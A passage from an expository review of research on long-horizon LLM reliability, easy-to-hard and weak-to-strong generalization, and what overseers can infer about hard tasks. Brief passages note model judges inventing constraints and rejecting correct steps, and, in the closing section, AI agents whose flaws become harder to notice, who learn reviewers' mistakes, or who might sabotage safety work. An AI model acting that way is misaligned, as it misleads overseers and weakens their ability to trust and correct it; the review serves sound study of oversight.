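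The evidence for the mechanism is indirect because Raju and Netrapalli didn't measure errors in attention directly. The formula has two adjustable parameters for every curve, and a version in which errors grow with the square root of the length fits about equally well. They prefer the version above because it gives more plausible values of $q$.

### Noise or a change of method?

The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy was erratic, as described earlier. If a model uses the same method at every length, $r$ and $q$ stay the same, and accuracy can only fall as problems get longer. Accumulated noise therefore can't explain the erratic results.

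The prompt that restored a smooth curve had the model split both numbers into digits, reverse both lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, process the carries, and then reverse and join the result, writing down every stage. With these instructions, the accuracy of all three models followed the formula. An erratic curve is therefore a reason to suspect that the model is changing methods, which can be tested by prescribing one method.

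However, a smooth curve doesn't show that a model is following the right procedure. The two-column adder described earlier makes only systematic errors, failing at about 0.45% of the places where a long carry could start. Yet on random sums, its accuracy falls almost exactly as if it were making independent slips with a step accuracy of 99.55%. A tester can tell the difference by comparing chosen sums of the same length. Random slips should affect them about equally, but the adder always fails on 99…9 + 1 and never fails on sums without carries.

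### Changing what the model reads

If irrelevant text causes errors, making the relevant text easier to find may help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this on products of 7,869 and a longer number. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that a power of $x$ labels each digit's place, much like the index hints used in training. According to the fitted curves, Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at about 17 digits with this prompt, compared with about 8 with the ordinary one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, reached only about 12 with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

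Another option is to shorten the history. In the running-sum task, models stayed accurate for much longer when they were given only the most recent turns, because the input contained fewer of their old mistakes. This works because the latest total is all the next step needs from the history.

Removing text can hurt performance in other tasks. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, it could no longer complete MD5. When they moved the same reasoning into the model's visible replies, it still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. This model seems to need its earlier reasoning to be where its training format puts it.

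Adding text can also cause errors. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, the previously perfect count went wrong in all 20 runs. A relevant list of the codes seen so far also made the count fail in every run, although it helped somewhat with duplicates. In contrast, with a short reminder of the correct count, the count recovered from a planted error within two steps, and the irrelevant text caused no errors in it. But the reminder came from a program that already had the correct answer. Most real tasks would need some other reliable way to keep track of the state.

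### One step at a time, with a vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and gave the model no history except the previous move. The task was the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

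The team also put every step to a vote. They drew answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For a model that gets 1% of single steps wrong, this gives:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves |
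|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 69 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 673,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, $k$, makes errors about 99 times rarer, while the number of calls grows only in proportion to $k$. With a lead of three, most steps need just three calls because the first three answers agree.

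After estimating error rates on a sample of steps, the team chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode, because it was accurate enough and cheap. They set $k = 3$, and the model completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. By contrast, the much stronger reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested failed at eight or nine disks when they had to write the whole solution in one response.

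The weak point of voting was its assumption that errors on repeated attempts at a step are independent. Before the full run, the team tried 10,000 random steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. They also had the system discard answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because early tests suggested that such answers were more often wrong. In the full run, the usual error rate was around one in 1,000, but it rose to about one in ten once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. Discarding suspect answers mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, and hardly changed the average error rate. Even so, a few steps were unusually difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

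Voting helped much less in the running-sum task, where a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma3-12B only marginally. One likely reason is that every vote was based on the same history, so earlier mistakes could affect all of them. Meyerson's calls shared only the current position and the last move.

The vote also has to cover everything that could go wrong. In one version of the MD5 test, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model and took a majority of three answers for each calculation. This made the arithmetic reliable, but most failures happened because the main model carried the wrong numbers to the next call, a step that no vote checked. In Meyerson's system, the model's answer included the new position, so the vote covered that too.

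Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so their result concerns execution, not working out how to solve a puzzle. It shows that a model with an ordinary error rate can execute a very long procedure if someone can divide it into small steps with a short, complete description of the state. The team had some early success getting models to divide multiplication problems themselves, but whether most important tasks can be divided this way is an open question.

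### Steps that most votes get wrong

Voting lowers accuracy on a step when a model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly. If 60% of its answers to a step contain the same mistake and the other 40% are correct, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten. One such step is enough to ruin a long task, however reliable the other steps are.

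In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a strategy for Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places, and asked for one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it failed on a few particular moves more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but wrote down the new board incorrectly, typically leaving out one checker from a long row of identical ones. Small transformers had similar trouble copying repeated symbols. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, though they didn't test this.

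One solution is to let the model look ahead. If all the model's one-move answers agree, the program accepts that move. Otherwise, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences. This can help because the model may get a step right as part of a longer sequence even when it gets that step wrong in isolation.

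| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One move per call | With voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The method used four to five times as many tokens as voting alone on the larger puzzles. It also can't help when all the first answers make the same mistake, because the program then never looks ahead. This happened often enough on the largest puzzles tested with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 first answers per step to find a disagreement. Different models had trouble with mostly different steps, so a vote among several models might be a better safeguard than more votes from one.

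### Checking and repairing steps

A check can catch mistakes that a vote would accept, provided it uses different information. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, a checker catches 90% of those errors, and the model retries each caught step with the same chance of success. About one accepted step in 1,000 will be wrong, which extends the horizon from 69 steps to nearly 700. If the model repeats the same mistake on every attempt, the checker can stop the run but not fix the error.

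The calculation also assumes that the checker can identify a correct step. A program can easily check whether a move in the Tower of Hanoi is legal, but a legal move can still be the wrong one. For example, the two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro that took turns in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' experiment would mostly have passed a legality check.

When no program can check a step, a developer might ask a model to judge it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge individual steps taken by tool-using agents. The models missed small factual errors in long texts and subtle misuse of tools. They also rejected correct steps because they applied rules too strictly or invented constraints. Rejecting a correct step only wastes time if the agent repeats the step, but it can introduce an error if the agent changes a right answer.

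Asking a model to check its own work is even less reliable. In the running-sum task, models were told to verify the previous total before each new step. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Once a check finds an error, the right repair depends on what the error has changed. In a running sum, correcting the last total is enough. But an agent may already have changed a file or sent a message, and deleting the mistake from its transcript doesn't undo that. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this point and cites experiments by Gumaan in which small models repeated a failed action most often when the failed step no longer appeared in their history. A safer repair restores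 both the transcript and the environment to the last correct state, although that isn't possible for a message that someone has already read.

### Running a program instead

When a model can express a procedure exactly, the most effective remedy is to have it write and run a program. A computer can carry out a million additions or disk moves with practically no errors, and it does not imitate its own earlier mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that all eight of their tasks are easy to solve this way.

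Exact tools remove only the errors in the operations they perform, so it matters how much of the procedure they cover. In the MD5 test, the tools never made an arithmetic error, but the model still had to call them 196 times and carry the numbers between calls. A single program containing the loop would need one call, and the numbers would never pass through the model.

Some steps have no exact definition that a program could follow. In counting the complaints in 500 letters, for example, a program can keep the count and go through every letter, but a model still has to judge whether each letter is a complaint. Dividing the work this way still helps, because a wrong judgment affects only that letter and doesn't make the model lose its place in the list.

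A program also can't correct a mistake in its own instructions. The strategy in Meyerson's prompts, for example, works for an even number of disks. One common strategy of this kind moves the smallest disk one peg to the right on every other turn, going from the third peg back to the first, and makes the only legal move of another disk on the turns in between. With 20 disks, this moves the stack to the third peg. With 21, a program following the same rule makes 2,097,151 legal moves and leaves the stack on the second peg.

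Running the program again, or taking a vote among a hundred copies, gives the same wrong result. A test with three disks would reveal the error after seven moves, but tests with two, four or six disks never would.

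## Does training on easy questions help with hard ones outside exact algorithms?

Most questions in science, mathematics and general reasoning have no exact procedure that a program could run. Researchers also can't rank their difficulty by digit count, so they must choose another measure, such as school grade, expert ratings or how often models fail.

The model's starting point also differs. A small transformer trained on 20-digit sums has to learn addition from those sums. A large language model's pretraining data probably included college textbooks, so if it gets better at college questions after training on primary-school ones, the easy examples may only have drawn out knowledge it already had. Easy-to-hard generalization means better performance on hard tasks after training with correct labels on easy tasks only, whatever the reason for the improvement.

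### Ten easy examples in a prompt

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones in school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (MMLU), trivia that combines several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models did on the question. Which questions counted as hardest often depended on the measure.

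The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a base model, which means that its developers had trained it only to predict text. The team measured its accuracy on hard questions with no examples ($U$), with eight to ten easy examples in the prompt ($E$), and with the same number of hard examples ($H$). The share of the hard-data gain that easy data recovered is then

$$\frac{E - U}{H - U}.$$

Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the accuracy gained from hard ones, for all the main measures. If accuracy were 40% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the share recovered would be 90%. In one case, examples with two or three reasoning steps were enough for the model to solve an eight-step problem about the yearly cost of a driving service.

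Some of these estimates are very uncertain. For StrategyQA, the share was 72%, give or take 93 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no benefit. The estimate for ARC, with difficulty measured by school grade, was more precise, at 96%, give or take 10 points. The share fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

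Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining. They also tried trivially simple questions in the same format to test whether the examples show only the answer format. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation, though it could account for much of the gain.

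### A judge trained on easier mathematics

Labels for easy problems can also train a model to judge answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained reward models, which score answers, on levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5.

One of their test problems shows why the ability to judge solutions might extend to harder problems than the ability to produce them. If $y$ varies inversely as $\sqrt{x}$ and $y = 15$ when $x = 24$, what is $x$ when $y = 3$? The answer is 600, but one model made a mistake while rearranging an equation and got 6.25. A judge that can rearrange equations can catch that mistake, even if it couldn't have planned the solution. Hard problems contain many steps like this that also occur in easy ones.

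The simplest use of a judge is to choose among many attempts. Weighted voting adds up the judge's scores for the attempts that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts answer 6.25 with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and two answer 600 with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. A plain vote picks 6.25, but the weighted vote picks 600 by 1.7 to 0.4. Judges trained on easy problems improved on plain voting, and the improvement was larger on hard problems.

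However, a judge can't pick a correct answer if every attempt is wrong. In a programming test, the team trained a 34-billion-parameter model and its judge on introductory problems. Choosing the best of 16 attempts raised the number of interview-level problems solved from 10 to 32 out of 300, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 55. On competition problems, the number rose from 0 to 3 out of 100, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 8.

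The team also used the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The next table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model that had first learned from worked solutions to easy problems:

| Further training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Hard problems, correct answers | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| All problems, correct answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
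| All problems, correct answers for easy ones only, plus the judge | 45.4% | 14.9% |

Correct answers to hard problems improved results less than a judge trained without any hard problems. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that, of the 500 test problems, the model in the last row solved 41 more of the easy ones and only seven more of the hard ones. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set that included hard problems, so their method did use some labels for hard problems.

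### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

The studies so far split questions into two or three broad groups, mostly by human standards. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They used item response theory, a statistical method that testing organizations use to compare exam questions. In its simplest form, each model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and the chance of a correct answer is

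$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' right and wrong answers. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got each one right.

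The ranking is very stable. Estimates from a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order, and two newer models not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions ranked as harder. More complicated formulas gave odd results, and one placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared translations of the same tests in 11 languages and also found that difficulty was the most stable of the estimated quantities.

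Kordi and colleagues' main results cover six datasets: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a collection of varied reasoning tasks), and MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each dataset. The team sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine. All seven had already been trained to answer questions, a step called instruction tuning. The baseline was each model's accuracy before the new training.

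Gains occurred mostly when training and test questions were about equally hard. As the gap in difficulty grew, accuracy fell and eventually dropped below the baseline. In MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin of questions helped with neighbouring bins but not with the harder half. In BBH, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions.

The pattern varied by dataset and model family. Training on ARC barely changed accuracy in any bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well across difficulties, while the Llama models mostly did not. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gains over the baseline were just as narrow.

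### What people find hard and what models find hard

Model-based difficulty estimates mostly had little relation to human ones. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the questions identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 in MATH but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, where questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models. School grade and expert ratings showed little relation to model difficulty.

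For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth of ARC, and three large models got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams is in the easiest tenth. Kordi and colleagues checked whether wrong answer keys could explain why strong models fail such simple questions, and found no systematic mislabelling in the hardest bins. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, under 4% of the bin.

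The correlations may be weak partly because of which questions were chosen. The MATH dataset here contains only level 5 problems, so we can't use it to test whether models find level 5 harder than level 1. Human measures of difficulty do predict average accuracy on groups of questions, since Hase and colleagues found that model accuracy fell as questions became harder by each of their main measures. These averages can differ even when human and model rankings of individual questions hardly match.

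Questions that people call hard can therefore include many that are easy for models, so a model's success on them may overstate how far it has generalized beyond what was already easy for it. But human difficulty is still the relevant measure for the practical problem, because it determines which questions people can label correctly.

### Why the findings differ

An earlier experiment suggests that the measure of difficulty isn't the main cause of the disagreement. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest ones, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than before and sometimes slightly worse. This is close to Kordi's pattern, even though the difficulty ratings came from human players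 and most training sets had 50,000 examples.

| Study | Baseline | Difficulty for | Training | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Base model, no examples | Mostly people | 8–10 examples in the prompt | Most of the hard-data gain |
| Sun and colleagues | Model fine-tuned on easy problems | People | Reinforcement learning with a judge | Small gain |
| Kordi and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model, no examples | Models | Fine-tuning on one bin of ten | Gain nearby, loss far away |
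| Burns and colleagues, chess | Base model that had read chess games | People | Fine-tuning on easy puzzles | No gain or slight loss |

The baseline score alone can change the conclusion. A model might score 50% on hard questions after easy training and 55% after hard training. If it scored 20% before training, easy training produced 86% of the gain that hard training did, but if it scored 52%, easy training lowered its score.

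Hase's baseline was sometimes very low. On GSM8K as a whole, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of problems with no examples and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen ones. Eight examples can't have taught it arithmetic, so it must mostly have learned from them how to approach and present such problems, and easy examples can teach that about as well as hard ones. Kordi's models could already answer questions, so they had less to learn from easy examples. The chess models also started from a strong baseline, because their training text included many games.

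Hase and Kordi both found that training on easy questions helps less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows. Hase usually compared the easiest group of questions with the hardest, but each group was broad. Kordi's ten narrow bins separate difficulty levels more cleanly.

The remaining difference is the training method. Unlike examples in a prompt, fine-tuning can overwrite something the model had learned. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because Hase and colleagues got similar results on three of their four datasets when they fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 160 examples.

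### Lost ability or narrow training?

When a model scores below its baseline on hard questions after training on one bin, it fails some questions that it could answer before. The training made the model less likely to use an ability it had, so these losses aren't evidence that the questions were beyond it.

Some of the harm is unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got significantly worse, even though the solutions were correct, so they had to use correct solutions written by similar models instead. Their tests also limited answers to 256 tokens, so training that changed how much working a model wrote could have changed its score on long mathematics problems.

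*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares two training methods on the same four-billion-parameter base model. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics examples lowered the model's score on MATH problems from 71.6% to 65.8% and its score on graduate-level science questions from 43.4% to 10.1%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the MATH score to 79.8% and left the science score unchanged. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and many of the failures after fine-tuning probably came from unreadable or missing answers rather than lost knowledge.

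General damage can't fully explain Kordi's grid, because it would affect near and distant bins equally, and the losses grew with distance. But the bins may differ in more than difficulty. BBH mixes many kinds of task, and if some kinds are easier than others, the easiest and hardest bins contain different tasks. Training on an equally large random sample from all ten bins would be a useful control. If that also lowered accuracy, the fine-tuning itself would be the cause. Prompting with examples from each bin would be another check, since it doesn't change the weights.

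The amount of data is another possible explanation. Kordi's bins contained between about 76 and 1,200 questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied both the size and the difficulty of the training set, using generated word problems whose difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations. Their base model had already been trained on problems with two to eight operations, and the test problems had two to 20.

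As in Kordi's study, training on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy test problems but lowered it on harder ones. Training on very hard problems with too little data lowered accuracy at every level. With more data, training on hard problems began to help on hard test problems, while training on easy problems improved little. The best training difficulty therefore rose with the amount of data, and it also rose with the strength of the base model.

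Liu and colleagues explain this with a bound on the extra error that a model makes on the test questions. Leaving out constants and a small remainder, it has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} \;+\; D.$$

Here $K$ measures how far training moves the model from its starting point, $n$ is the number of examples, and $D$ measures how much the training questions differ from the test questions. Four times as much data halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. When the test is hard, training on easy data makes $D$ large. Hard data makes $D$ smaller but may require a bigger change to the model, which increases $K$, so the first term stays small only if the data set is large. The team's interpretation is that harder data has a larger $K$, but the bound doesn't prove this.

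This helps explain why researchers have recommended easy, medium and hard data at different times. On three datasets of real questions, easy data gave the best result twice and medium data once. On the science dataset, the scores were 53.4% after easy training, 53.0% after medium and 41.2% after hard. Liu and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution, which is a rough measure because answer length tracked difficulty inconsistently for Kordi's models.

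### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard questions

Reinforcement learning may cause less damage, since the model practises on its own attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training only on easy instances improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on easy problems slightly improved performance on hard ones.

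By contrast, *Chart-RL* (2026) found that training a model on easy questions about charts lowered its scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard ones raised them by 17% and 12%. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites a similar finding by Pikus and colleagues that the most difficult examples help most when a developer can label only a fixed number.

These results are easier to reconcile if "easy" and "hard" refer to the model's own success rate. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question and learns only when some succeed and others fail. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

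$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 99% when $p$ is one half and 83% when $p$ is 0.2, but only 8% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. In *Chart-RL*, accuracy on the easy tasks quickly levelled off at about 0.9, while accuracy on the hard ones started at about 0.2 and kept rising, so the "hard" tasks were within the model's reach. Sun's model solved only about one in eight of the hard problems at the start, which may be one reason training on them did so badly.

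*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) trains a model on easier versions of problems that it never solves, and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became solvable this way, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. This also requires correct answers to the hard problems, so it doesn't help a developer who can label only easy questions.

It can be difficult to tell which problems a model cannot solve at all. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row and a 4% chance of failing 64 in a row. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined problems on which earlier work had reported hardly any improvement with training. It found that performance did improve, at about a third of the usual rate.

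Two further studies support training on a range of difficulties. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model wrote its own answers and learned from a teacher model's feedback on them. Students that practised only very easy or only very hard mathematics generally did worse than those that practised a varied mixture. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an image-and-text model on hard pictures raised its accuracy on similar pictures by 7% but lowered it by 14% on a test with unfamiliar image styles. Training on easy pictures did not cause such a drop. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning generalizes better partly because it concentrates on questions of medium difficulty, as the calculation above predicts.

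### Unreliable labels on hard questions

Suppose a school chemistry teacher has to label data for training a model on graduate chemistry. In the easy-to-hard setting, the teacher labels only school questions and gets them right, but the graduate questions have no labels. Alternatively, the teacher could label the graduate questions and get many of them wrong. Burns and colleagues studied this second setting, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's unreliable labels on the target task. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model ends up more accurate than its supervisor.

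They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and then had it label new examples. A much larger model from the GPT-4 family, the student, trained on those labels. They compared the student's performance with the supervisor's and with that of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the correctly trained model 80%, the student has recovered half of the performance gap.

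On 22 language tasks, students often recovered about half of the gap or more when the supervisor wasn't too weak. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student.

The type of error matters as much as the error rate. If a supervisor gets a random 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong, the correct label is still the more common one for every kind of question, so a student that learns the general pattern can beat its supervisor. If the supervisor makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, the student learns that mistake as part of the pattern. The two-column adder described earlier would make this second type of error. In experiments with simple classifiers, Burns and colleagues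 found that students clearly outperformed their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were random, but gained little when the errors were easy to imitate. Recovery also fell to almost zero when the team wrote the supervisor's label into each question.

The theoretical paper *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, the student's gain over its supervisor is roughly equal to how far their predictions still differ after training, so a student that copies its supervisor perfectly gains nothing.

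The two settings can overlap. Sun's judge learned from correct labels on easy problems, but its scores on hard problems were unreliable labels. Reinforcement learning on those scores therefore depended on both how well the judge generalized and what kind of mistakes it made.

A strong model can end up less accurate than its weak supervisor when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used it to label photographs with blur, noise and other kinds of damage. The strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of damage. They got better results on other image collections by combining several weak models, starting with the images on which all of them agreed and then learning which models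 to rely on.

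## What may an overseer conclude about hard tasks from success on easy ones?

Researchers can measure whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones because they have the answers to both. An overseer, anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model's work, often has answers only to the easy ones.

Suppose a law firm wants a model to find conflicting definitions in contracts. Its lawyers can check the model's report on a ten-page contract, but they don't have time to check a report on 400 pages. The model makes no mistakes on the short contracts. To conclude that its reports on the long ones will be right too, the firm has to assume that:

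1. the model succeeds on the tasks that people can check;
2. the hard tasks call for the same procedure;
3. the model uses that procedure and not a shortcut;
4. its errors stay rare on longer tasks;
5. it still aims at the task when nobody can check the result.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, with independent doubts about each, should be only 59% sure that all five are true, because $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If any premise is false, success on short contracts is a poor reason to expect success on long ones, though the model might still succeed on those by some other method.

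### How much do 300 successes show?

Even the claim that the model succeeds on checkable tasks rests on a sample. Suppose the lawyers draw 300 short contracts at random and the model gets them all right. If its chance of an error on each contract is $\epsilon$, the chance of a perfect run is $(1-\epsilon)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

A model that gets more than 1% of such contracts wrong would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run. In this sense, 300 successes with no failure support an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For large samples, dividing three by the number of successes gives nearly the same limit:

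| Successes with no failure | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 would raise the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If all 300 contracts come from one template, they may be closer to one test than to 300. Choosing a model by its score on the test also invalidates the calculation. If the firm tries ten models that each get 1% of contracts wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one makes no errors. The firm should therefore test the chosen model again on new contracts.

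The limit also applies only to contracts sampled in the same way. The two-column adder described earlier has a 26% chance of getting all of 300 random three-digit sums right. An overseer who saw it do so would correctly conclude that it gets fewer than 1% of such sums wrong, but it gets about 20% of random fifty-digit sums wrong.

### When nobody can grade the hard task

Reviewing a long contract may require only more of the comparisons used for a short one, or it may also require a new kind of step, such as working out whether two definitions conflict only after a later amendment takes effect. A lawyer can find out by working through a few long contracts in full and writing down every kind of step they require. If a kind of step never occurs in the short contracts, success on those contracts is no evidence that the model can do it.

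This check isn't available when even experts can't reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that having AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the agents never try to sabotage the work.

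The argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state a rule for it. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about how an AI system will behave in situations too dangerous to test. If developers reward the answers that people approve of, the agent doing the task can learn to repeat people's mistakes.

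Developers could instead train the agent on a related task that is easier to grade, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned what makes models behave honestly, which would help it design experiments. But it may have learned only how models behave in those tests.

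Measuring transfer from the proxy to the true task requires a score on each, and here nobody has a trustworthy score on the true task. Suppose reviewers approved 80% of the agent's experiment designs before the proxy training and 95% after it. The rate may have risen because the designs improved or because their flaws became harder to notice, and nobody could tell which from the approval rate alone.

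Bowkis and colleagues divide the case for a proxy into three claims. Performance on the proxy must reliably indicate performance on the true task, this link must hold in real use as well as in training, and the performance itself must hold up in real use. They are less worried about the move to real use, because developers can continue training on data from it. Further training doesn't help with the link between the two tasks, which would require either a theory that predicts generalization or a better way to judge the true task.

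Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but training an agent for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An agent may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, it might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Shared mistakes make it harder to combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all miss the danger if it were, that chance is at least 5%. The same problem limits voting among copies of one model.

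Most sciences can correct such errors over time. Most 19th-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.

The argument shows only that overseers would lack good evidence of transfer, not that transfer would fail. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting some evidence from tasks that only specialists can grade, and from research questions that scientists answered after the model's training data ended. Such experiments could expose a bad proxy. But these tasks all have answers that someone can check, so applying the results to tasks that nobody can grade would still be an extrapolation.

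### The case for broad generalization

Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, for the more optimistic view that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks that are hard to check. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so training on human feedback is enough to explain this success.

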